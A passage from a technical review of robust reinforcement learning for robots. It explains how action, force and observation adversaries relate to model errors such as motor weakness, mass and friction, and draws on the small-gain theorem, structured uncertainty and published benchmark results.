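The noisy game of Tessler and colleagues is a much better match for a loss of motor strength. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the robot executes $0.9a + 0.1b$, and both commands lie between −1 and 1. A motor that delivers a fraction $k$ of every command executes $ka$. Setting the two equal gives

$$b = 10\,(k - 0.9)\,a$$

The adversary's action ranges from $b = a$ for a healthy motor, with $k = 1$, to $b = -a$ for the motor in the earlier example, which delivers only 80% of each command. Every value in between is also allowed, so an adversary that sees $a$ can reproduce any loss of up to 20% exactly, at every command and for each motor separately. In general, it can reproduce losses of up to $2\alpha$.

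A noisy adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ doesn't fully cover motors that are stronger than the simulator assumes. If the agent commands 1, the robot executes at most 1, which happens when the adversary chooses $b = 1$. To imitate a motor that is 20% too strong, the adversary would need $b = 3a$, which is possible only for commands up to a third of the maximum. Cha and colleagues varied motor strength by 20% in both directions for the methods they compared against. At full command, the adversary can reach only the lower half of that range.

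The losses that the game covers also depend on the range of commands. A drone's rotor usually pushes in only one direction, so its commands run from 0 to 1 and $b = -a$ isn't available. The most harmful choice is then $b = 0, and the game covers losses of only up to 10%. To imitate the drone that was 50% heavier than its model, and so in effect lost a third of its thrust, $\alpha$ would have to be at least one third.

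Tessler and colleagues linked this game to errors in mass on the intuition that a heavier robot resembles one with an adversary pushing the opposite way. This is correct for the cart. A cart that is 25% too heavy accelerates exactly like one whose motor has lost 20% of its strength, so $\alpha = 0.1$ covers it. The adversary cannot imitate a lighter cart at full command, for the same reason that it cannot imitate a stronger motor. The match is worse with gravity. A load on an outstretched arm pulls the arm down even when the command is zero, and the adversary then has only a tenth of the motor's strength to imitate that pull.

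Weak motors are hard for a force adversary to imitate for a different reason. Any outside push changes the overall momentum of a hopper in the air, but the hopper's own motors can't, because each motor turns two neighbouring links in opposite directions.

### Errors that enter through the motors

Control engineers have a general way of sorting such cases. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, write the system, apart from random noise, as

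$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + f(x_t)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command, and $f$ the unknown error in the model. The matrix $B$ describes what the commands can do to the state. The error is matched if $f(x)$ always lies in the range of $B$, meaning that some command would have had the same effect. Otherwise it is unmatched. A controller that has learned a matched error can cancel it by subtracting the corresponding command, if the motors have enough strength to spare.

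An action adversary changes only the commands, so its induced uncertainty set contains only matched errors. The designer can work out how large a budget is needed to reproduce a matched error, but no budget is large enough to reproduce an unmatched one.

For a quadrotor, Wu and colleagues count a falling battery voltage, damaged propellers and the wrong mass as matched errors. According to *Geometric L1 Adaptive Attitude Control for a Quadrotor Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2019), a wrong moment of inertia produces a matched error that depends nonlinearly on both the drone's state and the command.

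Disturbances have an advantage over domain randomization for matched errors that no setting of the simulator's parameters can reproduce. Cha and colleagues point out that domain randomization does not cover such errors. To test this, they added springs to the joints of the simulated TOCABI robot, which no agent had encountered in training, and commanded it to walk at 0.8 m/s. Agents trained with domain randomization failed completely, and those trained with the random torques of Campanaro and colleagues reached 0.06 m/s. Agents trained with state-dependent torques, computed by neural networks with random weights, reached 0.36 m/s. These torques were capped at 50 Nm, which such a spring exerts at a deflection of about 11 degrees, so they probably covered the springs only partly. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of these torques, because even without springs the agents trained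 with them walked at 0.83 m/s, while those trained with domain randomization walked at 0.42 m/s.

A side wind on a quadrotor is a standard example of an unmatched error. All four rotors push along the same axis of the drone's body. By changing their speeds, the controller can adjust the thrust along this axis and turn the drone about three axes, but it can't immediately produce a sideways force. It can lean the drone into the wind and use part of the thrust against it. *L1-Adaptive MPPI Architecture for Robust and Agile Control of Multirotors* (2020) leaves sideways errors to the ordinary controller for this reason. But leaning takes time, and the drone drifts until it has leaned far enough. If all errors are matched and the hardware is fast enough, Wu and colleagues can make their bound on the eventual tracking error as small as they like, but unmatched errors keep the bound from shrinking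 to zero. A drone trained against an action adversary is never exposed to a sideways force in training, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

On legged robots, an error can switch between matched and unmatched within a single step. No motor acts directly on the position or tilt of the body, so a load on the robot's back is unmatched while all its feet are in the air. Once the feet are on the ground, the legs connect the body to the floor, and weaker joint torques make the body sag just as a load would. This helps explain how disturbances to the joints alone could prepare the robots of Campanaro and colleagues for payloads of up to 42% of their weight. The imitation is incomplete because a real load also presses the feet harder against the floor, which gives them more grip.

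No action adversary can imitate slipping on a slippery floor. In the example above, a foot that slides on the slippery floor pushes the robot forward with only 100 N. On the simulator's rough floor, a foot under the same normal force slides only when friction reaches its limit of 500 N. By altering the motor commands, the adversary can make the foot slide or reduce the forward force to 100 N, but not both at once.

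## When does resisting disturbances guarantee tolerance of a wrong model?

An adversary that can't reproduce a model error exactly may still prepare the agent for it. By a theorem in control theory, a controller that responds weakly to disturbances must also stay stable when its model is wrong. This theorem is the best argument for Pinto and colleagues' hypothesis, and a system whose state is a single number is enough to show how it works.

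### A loop that survives pushes but not a wrong coefficient

The controller's task is to keep the state $x$ near zero. At each step the simulator computes

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Without control, $x$ grows by 20% per step. The controller applies $u = -0.4x$, which gives $x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + w_t$, so $x$ shrinks by 20% per step without a disturbance. An adversary with a budget of 1 per step can keep $x$ away from zero. At $x = 5$, however, the 20% shrinkage equals 1, the most the adversary can add, so if $x$ starts within 5 of zero, it stays within 5 of zero.

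Suppose the real coefficient is 1.45 instead of 1.2. The loop then multiplies $x$ by 1.05 at every step, so $x$ grows without limit even with no external disturbance. The model error has the same effect as a disturbance of $w = 0.25x$, which stays within the budget of 1 until $x$ reaches 4. Starting from 0.1, $x$ reaches 4 at step 76 and passes the supposed limit of 5 at step 81. An engineer who stopped the test after 50 steps would see $x$ at only 1.1 and might well approve the controller.

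The wrong coefficient is dangerous because it creates a second feedback loop, in which a larger state produces a larger disturbance, which in turn produces a larger state. Whether this growth dies out depends on how strongly the state and the disturbance amplify each other.

### Gain and the small-gain theorem

Engineers usually measure a signal by its energy, the sum of its squares over time, and write $\|w\|$ for the square root of that sum. The gain from $w$ to $x$ is the largest possible ratio of $\|x\|$ to $\|w\|$ when the system starts at rest. The loop above has a gain of 5. A steady push comes closest to this ratio, because a push of 1 eventually holds $x$ near 5.

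The small-gain theorem goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966). Zames wanted stability conditions that didn't require a system to be linear or unchanging over time. If a stable loop has gain $g$ from disturbance to output, it remains stable under any model error that takes this output as its input and has a gain below $1/g$. In the example, the loop remains stable under any such error with a gain below 0.2.

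The proof is short. The loop guarantees $\|x\| \le 5\|w\| + c$, where $c$ depends on the starting state. An error with gain $d$ guarantees $\|w\| \le d\,\|x\|$. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

$$\|x\| \le 5d\,\|x\| + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|x\| \le \frac{c}{1 - 5d} \quad \text{if } d < 0.2$$

The total energy of $x$ is therefore finite, so $x$ must decay to zero. The argument does not rely on the form of the error, which may be nonlinear, vary over time or depend on past states.

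The coefficient of 1.45 is an error of 0.25, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The inequality $\|x\| \le 5\|w\|$ still holds while $x$ diverges, but it doesn't keep $x$ bounded, because $w$ grows as fast as $x$ does. Even an error that keeps the loop stable raises its gain for outside pushes, from 5 to 10 for an error of 0.1 and to 20 for an error of 0.15.

An adversary whose budget is $0.2|x|$ can reproduce any coefficient error up to 0.2 at every state, but one with a constant budget of 1 can reproduce an error of 0.2 only while $x$ is within 5 of zero. If $x$ starts in that range, the guarantee against the constant-budget adversary also means that $x$ stays there under the coefficient error, but the guarantee does not cover starting points outside the range.

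### The game behind the norm

In linear systems, the largest energy ratio is the H-infinity norm. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, give a version for noisy nonlinear systems that averages the energies. Minimising the norm directly is usually difficult, so engineers pick a target $\eta$ and look for a controller whose norm stays below it. This turns the problem into a zero-sum game, which Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard developed in a 1991 textbook:

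$$\min_{\pi} \max_{w} \sum_t \left( \|y_t\|^2 - \eta^2 \|w_t\|^2 \right)$$

Here $y$ is the output to keep small, and the second term penalizes the adversary for its pushes, as in the game of Morimoto and Doya. In the example, take $y = x$. With $\eta = 4$, a steady push of 1 eventually gives the adversary a net reward of $25 - 16 = 9$ per step, indefinitely. With $\eta = 6$, the same push gives it $25 - 36 = -11$ per step. The net reward changes sign at $\eta = 5$, which is the gain of the loop.

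The adversary in this game can choose any sequence of disturbances, but the most harmful one has the same effect as an error in the model. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives this disturbance for linear systems and finds that it is a fixed linear function of the state the system is about to reach. For the loop above with $\eta = 6$, this works out to about $w = 0.08x$. As $\eta$ falls to 5, it becomes $w = 0.2x$, which is exactly the coefficient error that takes the loop to the edge of instability.

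The controller that best resists disturbances also tolerates the most error in the model. With $u = -1.2x$ the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = w_t$, which has a gain of 1. No controller can do better, because each disturbance reaches the state in full before the controller can react. The small-gain theorem now allows any coefficient between 0.2 and 2.2, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for $u = -0.4x$. A fixed-budget adversary would lead to the same controller if the aim were to keep the largest $|x|$ small, since doubling every disturbance to a linear loop that starts at rest doubles the response. In this example, learning to resist disturbances is the same as learning to tolerate a wrong coefficient, though the resulting controller uses three times as much control effort as $u = -0.4x$ at the same $x$.

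### What the guarantee gives up

For the original controller, $u = -0.4x$, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for constant errors between −0.2 and 0.2. But a constant error $d$ makes the loop factor $0.8 + d$, and the loop is stable whenever this factor lies between −1 and 1. The loop therefore tolerates any constant error between −1.8 and 0.2, a range five times as wide as the theorem guarantees.

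The condition has to be this cautious because gain measures only the size of an error, and two errors with the same gain can have different effects. The errors $w_t = -x_t$ and $w_t = -x_{t-1}$ both have a gain of 1. The first multiplies $x$ by −0.2 at each step, so $x$ quickly decays to zero, while the second makes $x$ oscillate forever. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* shows that a modified form of the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for nonlinear systems with nonlinear, time-varying errors. A less cautious condition therefore requires more information about the error.

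Knowing the range of the error is enough here. If an engineer takes 0.4, the middle of the safe range, as the nominal coefficient, the loop has factor 0 and gain 1. The theorem then covers errors of up to 1 in either direction, which is the whole safe range. In training, the adversary's disturbance should therefore lie between $-1.8x$ and $0.2x$, not in a band centred on zero.

With several errors at once, it also matters where each of them acts. Take two states $a$ and $b$, where $a$ drives $b$ but not the other way round:

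$$a_{t+1} = w^a_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = 10\,a_t + w^b_t$$

Suppose each state's coefficient has its own error, so that $w^a = d_a a$ and $w^b = d_b b$. The system is stable as long as both errors are below 1 in size. But its H-infinity norm is about 10.1, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors up to about 0.099. This limit is so low because the theorem also covers errors such as $w^a = 0.1b$, which would let $b$ drive $a$ and create a feedback loop that never dies out. If the engineer knows that no such path exists, the limit is stricter than necessary.

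Control engineers call this kind of knowledge structured uncertainty. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a measure for it, the structured singular value $\mu$. Let the matrix $M$ describe how the system responds to disturbances at one frequency, and let the matrix $\Delta$ describe the model errors that feed the response back. The definition looks for the smallest error of the permitted structure that lets the loop sustain itself:

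$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\, \bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \text{ has the permitted structure},\ \det(I - M\Delta) = 0 \,\}}$$

The size of the error, $\bar\sigma(\Delta)$, is its largest singular value. If no permitted error can sustain the loop, $\mu$ is zero. In the example with two states, $\Delta$ has $d_a$ and $d_b$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu$ is 1 at every frequency. The loop therefore tolerates permitted errors of size less than $1/\mu = 1$, which is the correct answer.

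Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, calls model errors "entirely different from uncertain input signals" because they can destabilise a stable system. He shows that the H-infinity norm test is exact if the engineer knows only the size of a linear error, but can be arbitrarily conservative if the error has structure. A single test using the structured singular value, $\mu$, can also cover both outside disturbances and model errors by treating the performance requirement as one more error in the loop.

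$\mu$ is hard to compute, but changing the units of the signals until the norm is as small as possible gives an upper bound. In the two-state example, measuring $b$ in much larger units shrinks the 10 towards zero and lowers the norm to 1. Doyle reports that when the errors are independent and may shift a signal's phase as well as its size, this bound is exact for up to three errors and seldom more than about 15% too high for larger numbers. But a mass or a friction coefficient is a real number, and with two or more such parameters, his upper bound can be far above $\mu$. Designing a controller to minimise $\mu$ is also difficult, because the usual method alternates between improving the controller and improving the units, and may not find the best combination.

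### What deep reinforcement learning leaves out

Fixed budgets look better in the linear example than they would on a robot, because real motors have limits. Suppose that $u$ can't exceed 2 in size. Pushes of up to 1 still keep $x$ within 5, but a steady push of 1.1 takes $x$ past 5, where the controller is already using its maximum force, and $x$ then grows without bound. A good result at one budget therefore doesn't guarantee a good result at a budget 10% larger. The tolerance of model errors also comes to depend on the starting state. From $x = 6$ the nominal system recovers, while a system with a coefficient of 1.35 diverges, even though the error of 0.15 would be safe without the motor limit.

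The small-gain theorem also requires the gain to be measured at the signal that drives the model error. For a wrong coefficient, that signal is $x$. For a weak motor, it is the command $u$. Since $u$ is $0.4x$ in size, the gain from $w$ to $u$ is 2, so the loop tolerates a motor that loses up to half its strength. Direct calculation gives the same limit, because a fractional loss $e$ makes the loop factor $0.8 + 0.4e$, which reaches 1 at $e = 0.5$. A hopper's reward mostly measures forward speed, but accelerations drive the error from a wrong mass. Pushes that barely affect the reward may still have a large effect on accelerations.

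Discounting weakens the link further. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sum of squared states is finite even though the diverging loop's state grows by 5% per step, because $0.9 \times 1.05^2$ is less than 1. With the more usual factor of 0.99, the sum is finite only if the state grows by less than about 0.5% per step.

Researchers don't normally compute the gain. A trained adversary gives only an underestimate of the gain $g$, so the tolerance $1/g$ calculated from it is too large. Even in linear systems, training doesn't reliably find the solution of the game. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) found that the popular scheme of greedily alternating between the two players can easily destabilise the system.

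### Attempts to restore the gain condition

Several groups have tried to restore a limit on gain in training. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Tian and colleagues, 2019) requires the expected total cost to stay below $\eta^2$ times the total size of $w$, where $w$ includes both outside disturbances and modelling errors. This isn't enough for modelling errors, as the diverging loop shows. If $w$ depends on the state, the bound limits the cost only when the error's own gain is small enough, and checking that takes a separate calculation.

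Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, extended this idea to games with a learned adversary. They train a third network to represent a function $F$ of the state, comparable to stored energy, and penalise both players whenever

$$F(s') - F(s) > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2 \|w\| - \|r\|\right)$$

If the inequality never occurred, the stored energy could rise only when the adversary supplied energy, and $\lambda$ would limit the gain from disturbance to reward. As written, this limits the size of the reward itself. A hopper that continues to earn reward after the pushes have stopped would exceed any such limit, so the condition makes literal sense only if $r$ is a cost that decays to zero. The theorem also requires $F$ to be non-negative, but the method fits the network to estimates of how much better each action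 is than the average, which are often negative. Violations can also still occur, because the penalty only discourages them. The method therefore doesn't guarantee reward under disturbances or tolerance of an incorrect mass.

It nevertheless did well in tests with changed masses. Zhai and colleagues multiplied the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, which gave 100 combinations, and counted those in which the robot failed less than 2% of the time:

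| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Force adversary | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Noisy action adversary | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Domain randomization over the test masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Force adversary with gain penalty | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The penalty probably helped by keeping the training stable. When Zhai and colleagues raised the limit on the adversary's force, ordinary adversarial training failed on both pendulums, while training with the penalty still worked against stronger adversaries. The noisy action adversary made the agent worse than no adversary on three of the four tasks. Zhai and colleagues suggest that disturbances to the motors may not correspond to changes in mass in robots with several joints, which fits the finding that action adversaries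 can produce only matched errors.

*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied a gain constraint to a four-legged robot. The agent has to keep its cost, which measures errors in speed, orientation and body height, below $\eta$ times the size of the push. Long, Yu and colleagues proved that an agent achieves this on average over time if a related inequality holds in every state it keeps visiting, but training enforces the inequality only on average over sampled states. They then froze the trained agents and trained a new adversary against each one. The constrained agent withstood many attacks, while the agents without the constraint fell at the first. One of these, which had trained against an adversary, fell immediately even under random pushes.

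Long and colleagues quote the small-gain theorem, but they don't use it to calculate a tolerance for any physical constant. It wouldn't apply directly to a payload, because a 5 kg load pulls down with 49 N even if the robot tracks its commands perfectly, so no multiple of the tracking error can account for the force. A fixed budget suits the weight of a load better, and the constraint, if it held, would limit the cost the weight causes. The robot also walked on greasy surfaces, but the researchers had separately randomised friction and motor strength during training, so the result can't be credited to the adversary.

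The 2025 method of Lee and Lee penalizes the adversary by $\eta^2\|w\|^2$ and adjusts $\eta$ during training until the estimated value of the game is close to zero. A value of zero or less means that the ratio of total cost to total disturbance energy is at most $\eta^2$. This holds for the adversary they trained, but an H-infinity bound must hold for all disturbances, and they estimate the value from small batches of data. In their later paper, *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee train on the ratio itself and state that this gives no formal guarantee of the H-infinity type.

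### A proof that covers a parameter

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) proves a guarantee that covers errors in a physical constant, the strength of a motor. The motor has limited torque and balances a simulated pendulum. The disturbance can raise or lower the motor's torque by up to 25% at any moment. The guarantee therefore covers every motor that delivers between 75% and 125% of the expected torque, as well as errors that change from one step to the next.

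The researchers train a controller together with a stored-energy function $V$, which must not rise at any step under any disturbance within the budget. The adversary uses gradient descent to search for combinations of state and disturbance that break this rule, rather than playing whole episodes, and training continues on the combinations it finds. After training, a verification program, α,β-CROWN, computes guaranteed bounds over whole regions of states and disturbances, splitting any region where the bounds are too loose. The proof rests on these bounds, so it doesn't depend on how good the adversary was.

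The proof covers only a limited set of starting states, which is unavoidable because the motor's torque is limited, and it excludes a tiny region around the upright position. The set has an area of 8.1 in the plane of angle and angular velocity, compared with 6.0 for the initial controller. An older method, which uses cruder bounds for the torque limit and for the sine in the pendulum's equation, certifies an area of only 0.80.

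For the same pendulum, Junnarkar and colleagues also certified a controller against disturbances with a fixed limit of 0.075 Nm, and proved that the gain from disturbance to state is at most 100. With this bound, the small-gain theorem guarantees tolerance only of model errors that change the torque by less than 0.01 Nm per unit of state, or an error of about 1.4% in the torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum. The true gain may be lower, since they chose the bound of 100 in advance. Still, the proportional budget gave a much more useful result for the motor, because it limits the disturbance in proportion to the signal that drives the error.

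Even the proof for the motor doesn't quite extend to mass. A heavier pendulum responds less to the motor, and the disturbance can imitate that effect. But friction also slows a heavier pendulum less, which the disturbance can't imitate because it depends only on the motor's torque. The engineers would have to add this second error to the proof. Training and verification took 115 minutes on a powerful desktop computer for a pendulum with two state variables and a controller with two more. By comparison, the hopper has 11 state variables, and its foot hits the ground at every hop.

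## Why does tolerance of false observations not carry over to changed dynamics?

False observations do harm only through the agent's own reactions, so an agent can protect itself by reacting less to its sensors. When the dynamics change, as with a heavier load or a worn motor, the agent often needs to react more, because it can correct for the change only by reacting to what its sensors show.

### What false readings can imitate

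Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each state $s$, a set $B(s)$ contains the readings $\tilde{s}$ that the adversary's budget allows. The agent acts on one of these, while the robot moves from the true state $s$ according to the nominal model $P$. At state $s$, the adversary can therefore produce only these transitions:

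$$\mathcal{P}^{\pi}_{B}(s) = \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,P(\cdot \mid s, a) \;:\; \tilde{s} \in B(s) \Big\}$$

A false reading can only lead the agent to take an action that its policy would take at some nearby reading. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper, similarly describes an agent under attack as behaving like an undisturbed agent with a different policy. False readings can therefore produce only matched errors, and only those that the agent's own policy makes possible.

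Some real changes fall within this set. Suppose the policy is $u = -0.4x$ and the adversary shows the agent $0.8x$ instead of $x$. The command shrinks by 20%, which has the same effect as the motor losing 20% of its strength. If readings may be off by up to 1, the adversary can do this whenever $x$ is within 5 of zero. But no false reading can reproduce a side wind on a drone or a foot sliding on a slippery floor.

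The set also depends on the policy, unlike the sets for the force and action adversaries. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, with three states and two actions, the best policy earns 100 when the readings are correct but nothing when the adversary can make any state look like any other. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss in every state earns 50 in both cases, because it ignores the readings. Zhang and colleagues consider robust Markov decision processes more suitable for changes in mass or length.

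### A car that brakes without looking

A 1,000 kg car approaches a wall 50 m away at 20 m/s. Its policy applies a constant braking force of 5,000 N whatever the sensors report. The car slows by 5 m/s every second and stops after $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ m. No false reading can change this, so the policy is robust to an observation adversary with any budget. But if the car's mass is 2,000 kg, it slows by only 2.5 m/s every second and needs 80 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

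Now consider a policy that reads the speed $v$ and the distance $d$ left to a target 40 m from the start. It continually recalculates the force that would stop a 1,000 kg car at the target:

$$F = 1000 \times \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The brakes deliver at most 15,000 N, and the policy applies all of it if the car passes the target. With the expected mass, $F$ stays at 5,000 N and the car again stops after 40 m. The heavier car slows too little at first, so $v^2/(2d)$ rises and the policy brakes harder. The car overshoots the target but stops after about 44 m, short of the wall. The policy corrects for the extra weight by reacting to speed and distance, without ever estimating the mass.

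The same reaction makes the car vulnerable to false readings. If the distance sensor adds 12 m to the true distance, even the 1,000 kg car aims for a point 52 m from the start and hits the wall. With the expected mass, the policy can tolerate a sensor error of just under 10 m. With twice the mass, it can tolerate only about 6 m, because the heavier car uses up some of the spare distance.

An engineer who trained against sensor errors of up to 12 m, in a simulator where the car always weighs 1,000 kg, would prefer the constant force. For that policy, the adversary's induced set contains only the model of the 1,000 kg car, and a larger budget adds no other models. An agent with memory could in principle work out the mass from how quickly the car slows, but training does not reward learning this if the mass never varies.

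### Smoothness regularization

A common defence against false readings is to make the policy smooth, so that similar readings lead to similar actions. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a bound on how much return the worst false readings can cost:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; C \,\max_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

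Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's value with correct readings and $\tilde{V}_\pi$ is its value under the worst false ones. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two action distributions give to the same set of actions. $C$ is $2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 19,800 but no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Both values are calculated under the nominal model, so the bound doesn't apply to a robot with a different mass.

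The researchers add a penalty, weighted by $\kappa$, to the training objective. For each state the agent visits, they look for the permitted reading that changes the action most, and penalise the squared size of that change. On a simulated humanoid, this raised the reward under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074. The reward without an attack also rose, from 5,271 to 6,624, so smoothness doesn't always reduce performance.

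We can see how the penalty affects feedback in the system $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$ from the previous section and in a stable variant with 0.8 in place of 1.2. The policy is $u = -k\tilde{x}$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the reading and $k$ is the feedback strength. An error of $\epsilon$ in the reading changes the command by $k\epsilon$, so the penalty is proportional to $k^2$.

| Coefficient in the simulator | Feedback $k$ | Lasting deviation of $x$ if readings are off by 1 | Loop stays stable if the real coefficient is higher by less than |
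|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

In the stable system, the two kinds of robustness conflict, because ignoring the sensors gives complete protection against false readings but the least tolerance of a wrong coefficient. In the unstable system, both require the agent to use its sensors, because otherwise $x$ grows without limit. Strong feedback then corrects the effects of both past false readings and a wrong coefficient. The smoothness penalty still favours a small $k$ in both systems, because it measures only how much a false reading changes the next command, not how well the loop recovers afterwards.

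Too much smoothing may have had this effect on the hopper. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) raised $\kappa$ to its largest value in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the hopper's reward without any attack fell to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for a well-chosen $\kappa$.

### Learned observation adversaries

The 2021 paper introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) as an alternative. When the agent's policy is frozen, choosing false readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so a second network can learn to do it. This produces much stronger attacks than earlier methods, which mostly aimed for immediate damage. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant normally earned a reward of 5,687, but the learned adversary made it walk backwards and earn −872.

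ATLA trains the agent and this adversary in turn, much as Pinto and colleagues did with forces. There is an important difference, however. If a force adversary is frozen, the agent still sees the true state and faces an ordinary decision problem. If an observation adversary is frozen, the agent sees only distorted readings and may need earlier ones to work out where it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a recurrent network, which gives them memory. The table shows average rewards with correct readings, followed by rewards under the most harmful attack found:

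| Training | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The HalfCheetah trained with only the penalty lost about half of its normal reward, but attacks then reduced its reward only a little further. This would fit a gait that relies less on the sensors, though rewards alone can't confirm it. ATLA doesn't penalise feedback directly. In the unstable system above, an agent trained against an adversary that maximises long-run deviation would choose $k = 1.2$. This value also tolerates an increase of up to 1 in the coefficient, compared with 0.2 for $k = 0.4$. In the stable system, the agent would choose $k = 0$.

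Nakanishi and colleagues point out that alternating training needs twice as many interactions with the simulator. RobustRLlib, the library for comparing robust methods, ranks several variants of ATLA.

### An optimal regulator with almost no tolerance

Memory helps against false readings, but it can make a controller more sensitive to a wrong model. Control engineers know this from the linear-quadratic-Gaussian regulator, which has the lowest average cost for a linear system with random disturbances and sensor noise. Its Kalman filter estimates the state from the noisy readings, and the regulator sets the command in proportion to that estimate. In 1978, Doyle gave an example in which this regulator's tolerance of errors in motor strength is arbitrarily small.

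The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the example. The system has two state variables, and the sensor measures only one of them. Let $f$ be the strength of the feedback, $d$ the strength with which the filter corrects its estimate after a reading, and $m$ the real motor strength as a multiple of the expected one. The loop can be stable only if

$$1 + (1-m)\,d f > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m < 1 + \frac{1}{d f}$$

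With $d = f = 10$, a motor just over 1% too strong makes the system unstable. With $d = f = 100$, an excess of just over 0.01% is enough. With perfect measurements of the whole state, the same feedback with $f = 10$ would keep the system stable for every $m \ge 0.4$.

The filter causes this fragility. Between readings, it predicts the effect of each command from the expected motor strength. Leaving out the noise, the error $e$ in its estimate follows

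$$\dot{e} = (A - KC)\,e + (m-1)\,B u$$

where $A$ and $B$ describe the system, $C$ the sensor and $K$ the filter's corrections. If $m = 1$, the last term vanishes and the error dies out whatever the commands are. Otherwise each command adds to the error, and the error leads to further wrong commands. As with the wrong coefficient in the previous section, the model error creates a second feedback loop.

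Preparing for more noise can reduce tolerance of changed dynamics. In this example $d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the intensity of the random disturbances that the engineer assumes. Assuming stronger disturbances increases $d$, which reduces tolerance for a motor that is too strong.

Doyle's result proves that a controller can be optimal for noisy sensors and still fail when a motor is 1% too strong. It assumes random noise and a regulator that minimises an average cost, so it doesn't directly apply to agents trained against an adversary. But an ATLA agent with memory may be vulnerable to the same problem, because it learns to interpret past readings in a simulator whose motors never change.

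### Tests of agents trained on false readings

Robustness to false readings of one size doesn't reliably carry over even to false readings of another size. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained HalfCheetah agents against attacks of a fixed strength. The agents coped well with that strength but poorly with much weaker or stronger versions of the same attack. Drawing the strength at random during training gave broader protection. The experiments used only three training runs per setting.

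Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained agents that play Atari games from the screen image. The adversarially trained agents had learned to withstand small changes to the pixels, through either a smoothness penalty or RADIAL, a method that uses guaranteed bounds on the agent's value estimates under false readings. When Korkmaz shifted the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units, these agents lost almost their entire score, while the ordinary agent lost almost nothing.

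The results are mixed, although Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more robust agents. In the game BankHeist, blurring the image lowered the ordinary agent's score by 98% and the score of the agent with the smoothness penalty by only 0.3%. Under most of the other changes at fixed settings, every agent lost nearly all of its score, so those comparisons show little. All of the changes affected only the image, not the rules of the games.

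Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, changed the actual starting state in Overcooked, a cooking game. They placed up to three extra items, such as an onion on an empty counter, and the agent saw them correctly. Averaging their scores over the six kitchens gives:

| Training | No extra items | Random items | Items chosen to do harm |
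|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, extended | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |

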